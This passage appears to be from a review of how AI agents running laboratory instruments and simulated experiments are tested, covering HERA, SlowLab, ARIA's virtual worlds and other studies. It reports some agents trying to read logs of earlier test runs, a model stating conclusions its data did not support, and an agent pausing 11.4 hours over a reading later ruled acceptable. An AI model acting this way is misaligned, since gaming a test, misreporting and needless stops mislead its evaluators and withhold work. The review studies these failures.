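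An agent also has to judge when it has searched enough to draw a conclusion. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that measures quantum devices at very low temperatures. In one session, the agent had to determine whether a device superconducts, meaning its electrical resistance falls to zero. It searched only part of the available voltage range and concluded that the device does not superconduct. The team's expert already knew that it does. After one message pointing out the unexplored range, the agent found the superconducting region.

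An agent can be right to stop even when its diagnosis is wrong. After 222 minutes without finding a clean surface, one of the microscope agents stopped and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by hand, which exposed a new area, and the agent finished in 29 minutes. The agent was right to ask for help, since its software could not turn the holder, but the tip had probably been nearly good enough. A test should grade the decision to stop and the diagnosis separately, and include some tasks that the agent can't finish alone.

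HERA also stopped when a leakage current rose unusually fast during a device check, although the voltage was within the written safety limits. It asked the operator, who ruled the leakage acceptable. The wait lasted 11.4 hours. This was a reasonable precaution, but an agent that stops at every odd reading would get little done, so a test should count needless stops as well as dangerous actions. The most important limits should not depend on the agent's judgment. In HERA, software checks each setting against the device's limits before any hardware moves.

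A grader needs complete records to assess how an agent used laboratory instruments. HERA can add entries to its measurement notebook but can't edit or delete them. Cheng and colleagues' harness stores each command with the readings that followed, so a grader can compare the agent's commands with what the instrument did. The record should also include failed measurements, calibrations and the material used.

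### SlowLab: one year in a simulated greenhouse

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests how well agents choose experiments when they can run only a few. Each agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for 365 days. For every crop, it sets a policy made up of six settings: the day temperature, the night temperature, the carbon dioxide level, the hours of extra light and two ventilation rules.

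A crop occupies its compartment for 180 days and cleaning takes two more, so each compartment can grow about two crops in the time available. The agent can't change a crop's policy after planting, and if it stops a crop early, it loses the harvest. The crop variety and the building's properties differ between sites, and the agent can learn about them only from its experiments.

At the end of the year, the agent recommends one policy. A hidden program simulates two crops under that policy in each of three years whose weather the agent has not seen. The score is the average profit margin, in euros per square metre.

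Ding and Feng ran three low-cost models twice on each of 48 unseen sites. Each run continued from the same initial planting in two versions, one where the agent could read sensors while the crops grew and one where it saw only the totals for each finished crop.

| Method | Recommendation before any experiment | With final totals only | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 | 29.34 |
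| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.31 | 28.02 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 29.24 | 28.90 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 30.38 | 29.62 |
| Bayesian-optimisation baseline | None | 34.34 | 33.62 |

With sensor readings, the models finished 4.0 to 5.6 euros below the baseline. All three differences were significant and clearly larger than 2 euros, which the team chose in advance as the smallest difference that matters. None of the models did significantly better than the standard grower setting, which requires no experiments.

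### How the baseline chooses its experiments

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried policy, the model gives a predicted profit μ and an uncertainty σ. The method then picks the policy with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the policy would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

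expected improvement = (μ − *m*<sub>best</sub>) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *m*<sub>best</sub>) / σ

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and φ is the height of the normal curve at *z*. Suppose the best crop so far earned 30 euros. A policy with a predicted profit of 31 and an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.1. A policy with a predicted profit of 29 and an uncertainty of 5 has an expected improvement of 1.5, so the method tries the second policy. It will probably earn less, but it has a better chance of a large gain.

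SlowLab's baseline was also given a good deal of prior information. It starts from the standard grower setting and searches only near the best policy it has tried. Ding and Feng tuned its statistical model beforehand on 788 simulated crops from other sites. The language models received neither the standard setting nor the results of those crops.

That advantage explains part of the gap, because the models' first recommendations already scored below the standard setting. But the baseline also improved more during the year, by 4.3 euros compared with 1.3 to 2.7 for the models. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain Bayesian optimiser without this preparation scored 7.3 euros below the standard setting, so the team replaced it before the main test. The result therefore doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation generally beats language models. A fairer comparison would give the models the standard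 setting too.

The study itself also had a silent error. In the first set of results, the software gave the baseline its inputs in the wrong order. Fixing this raised the baseline's score from 31.1 to 33.6. Its lead over GLM, which had been 1.4 euros and not significant, grew to 4.0 euros.

### Why the sensor readings changed nothing

No method scored significantly better with sensor readings than without them. The models made almost no decisions that the readings could have affected. In 94 to 100 percent of the runs with sensors, depending on the model, they waited until the first crops had finished before planting more, and by then they knew each crop's final profit. They could also have used the readings to stop a bad crop early, but they did so in only one of 288 runs.

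In one run, DeepSeek planted two compartments under the same policy on the first day and left the other two empty until day 180. It then tried two new policies, one that used a lot of light and heat and one that used little. Both did worse, so it recommended its original policy. It had checked the sensors repeatedly but tried only three policies all year. It could have planted the empty compartments at any time up to day 183, using what it had learned from the crops already growing.

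Better scheduling might not have helped, though. The baseline did plant two compartments mid-season based on sensor readings, and it gained nothing from them either. In this simulator, the totals from finished crops seem to contain most of the useful information.

To find out whether the models misread their results, Ding and Feng gave the evidence from 64 runs to the other methods and asked for new recommendations. On average, none of these was significantly better than the original recommendation. The models' main weaknesses therefore seem to be their starting points and their choice of policies to try.

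The models tested were cheap to run, at 5 to 8 cents each for a year's work in both versions, so stronger models may do better. The gap also depends on the simulator. When the team increased the heat exchange through the side walls at 16 sites, two models trailed the baseline by 2.2 and 0.9 euros, and MiMo beat it by 0.3 euros. In a separate check against data from real greenhouses, the simulator's errors in temperature and humidity exceeded the team's limits.

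### ARIA: hidden rules and noisy measurements

An agent in SlowLab can use what it already knows about growing plants. Researchers at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, tried to remove that advantage by putting agents in five virtual worlds that cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). Each world follows about five rules that don't hold on Earth. The agent has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules.

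GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three rules in any of the other worlds.

These scores are generous, because they count the best of three runs and don't penalise false rules. An agent that reports three true rules and two false ones gets the same score as one that reports only the three true rules. In a real laboratory, people might spend months building on the false ones. ARIA's researchers say they would like to add a penalty.

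In the second test, the agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. Measurements are noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers the score. The final score depends on the material's true quality, so the agent has to decide which promising results are worth measuring again.

When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini found better materials, but at a much higher cost. Across 50 runs of each setup, letting agents write code or keep notes on strategy helped surprisingly little. Some agents tried to read the logs of earlier runs, so the researchers isolated each run from the others.

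### ScienceBoard: real software without the instrument

Instruments often come with control programs that people operate with a mouse. *ScienceBoard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use scientific software of this kind, though none of it is connected to an instrument. The 169 tasks include displaying a protein's structure, editing a map and setting the date in a planetarium program. The tasks run in a virtual machine, and the grader reads the program's internal state to check whether each one is complete.

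The best agent, built on GPT-5, completed 24.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 60.3 percent for people. It came close to people in biochemistry, with 62 percent against their 69, where the software also accepts typed commands. With the mapping software, which relies mainly on the mouse, it completed only 6 percent of tasks, compared with 56 percent for people. Newer models would probably score higher, since GPT-5.5 completed 18.3 percent of tasks when agents could see only screenshots, and GPT-5 completed 9.2 percent.

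These results suggest that a typed command interface is safer for controlling an instrument. But the benchmark tests only whether an agent can operate a program. It runs in a virtual machine, which a tester can reset after a wrong click and which has no physical parts that drift or break.

### Agents on real equipment

Most reports of agents using real instruments describe demonstrations with a few runs, so it matters what people did themselves and what each team compared its results with.

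In 2023, Coscientist planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and wrote the code for the robot that ran them. Chemical analysis found the expected product in both cases. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes another early agent, ChemCrow, which made four known compounds on an automated platform at IBM. According to the paper, a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result.

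Boiko and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with a standard Bayesian optimiser at finding the conditions with the highest yield. GPT-4 did better, whereas the baseline did better in SlowLab. In both comparisons, the better method may have been the one with more prior knowledge, since GPT-4 was trained on a lot of chemistry text and SlowLab's baseline had the grower setting and data from the earlier crops. Neither comparison used real equipment. Coscientist looked up each yield in a table of published results.

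General knowledge of a field does not guarantee skill with its instruments. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 tasks with an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine probe. GPT-4o succeeded in 65 percent of attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse, although it had beaten other models on written questions about materials. Both models are long out of date.

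The largest of these experiments connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 designed 36,000 experiments over six months and analysed the results, while machines handled the liquids, incubation and measurements. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost per gram 40 percent below the previous best. That comparison shows that the whole system worked, but it doesn't separate GPT-5's contribution from the effect of running 36,000 experiments. To separate them, a tester would have to give an ordinary optimiser the same machines and the same number of experiments.

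Gomez and colleagues designed a more careful comparison, in which an expert measured two graphene devices, worked out how the layers in each were stacked, and sealed the answers. HERA then measured the same devices, with the answers hidden from both the agent and its operator. Its answers matched the expert's on both devices. However, there were two possible answers for one device and three for the other, so random guessing would get both right one time in six.

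The team therefore also had the expert grade the reasoning, and tested how much HERA depends on its library of written instructions from the laboratory. Without them, Claude Opus 5 got the second device wrong. Claude Fable 5 got it right but relied on claims that its data did not support. A grader who checked only the answer would have missed this. An Anthropic grant supported the study, and HERA runs on Anthropic's models.

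| Study | What the agent controlled | What people did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiko and colleagues | Liquid-handling robot with a heater, remote laboratory | Moved plates by hand, gave one hint in a separate colour task | Pure samples of the products |
| Mandal and colleagues | Atomic force microscope | Wrote the tasks | Other language models |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Experiment designs and analysis | Intervened little | Previous best cost |
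| 张, on Google's agent | Liquid-handling robot | Reviewed designs and plans, supervised the robot | Control samples |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tunnelling microscope | Trained the agent, made mechanical repairs | Images from before the run, expert's verdict |
| Gomez and colleagues | Electrical measurements in a cryostat | Wrote instructions and limits, cooled the devices, ruled on the leakage | Expert's sealed answers |

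### A staged test

A tester can find many faults cheaply before an agent touches valuable equipment. These four stages increase the realism and the risk step by step:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Runs whole experiments on simulated instruments, some with planted faults | How it handles faults that the simulator leaves out |
| Recorded data | Chooses the next measurement from the record of a real experiment | What would have happened after a choice nobody made at the time |
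| Supervised instrument | Proposes each action, which a person approves and runs | What it would do without corrections |
| Limited autonomy | Acts alone within fixed limits, on replaceable samples | How often rare accidents happen, or how it does on other instruments |

At the simulator stage, the tester can repeat a year-long experiment hundreds of times and let the agent break things. But passing is only weak evidence that the agent will work on real hardware. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) reports that its microscope software passed all 120 tests that needed no hardware, and that every test ran on a simulator. A simulator contains only the problems its makers thought of, which probably seldom include faults such as a bent tip.

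**Recorded data.** Gomez and colleagues took the record of a real HERA session, stopped it just before the main measurement, and asked six models to design that measurement. They did this 300 times, with or without the laboratory's written instructions. A program scored 239 of the designs by how well the measurement would distinguish the possible answers. In most of the other runs, the model asked for another preliminary check, a reasonable choice that this test could not follow up. With the instructions, every model's designs were better on average, and the median measurement would have taken 4.4 hours instead of 5.5. Replays like these are cheap enough to compare many models, but they test only one decision at a time, and a model may have seen the data in training if they are public.

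In HERA's supervised mode, the agent writes the code for each measurement and a person runs it. The tester should save the agent's code before anyone corrects it and grade that code as well as the final result. Otherwise the score partly reflects the supervisor's corrections. Supervised mode is also a good time to plant real but harmless faults, such as a blank sample.

**Limited autonomy.** HERA must confirm a list of conditions before it may work alone, including that the magnet is off and that the safety limits match the device. If it identifies a safety concern, it must stop and get permission before continuing. The tester should report every intervention, along with the instrument hours and material used.

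An agent that completes 20 independent runs without damaging anything could still have a true accident rate as high as 14 percent per run (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval). That risk may be acceptable for a cheap probe but not for an irreplaceable sample.

Success on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to success on others. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) reports 1,949 runs of 105 versions of a microscope agent on a set of 53 tests. Johnson and Abshire then tried to predict from an agent's design whether it would pass a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.78 for new designs on familiar tests but only 0.55 on unfamiliar tests. Laboratories should therefore test an agent on any new kind of task before using it for that task, starting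 with a supervised run.
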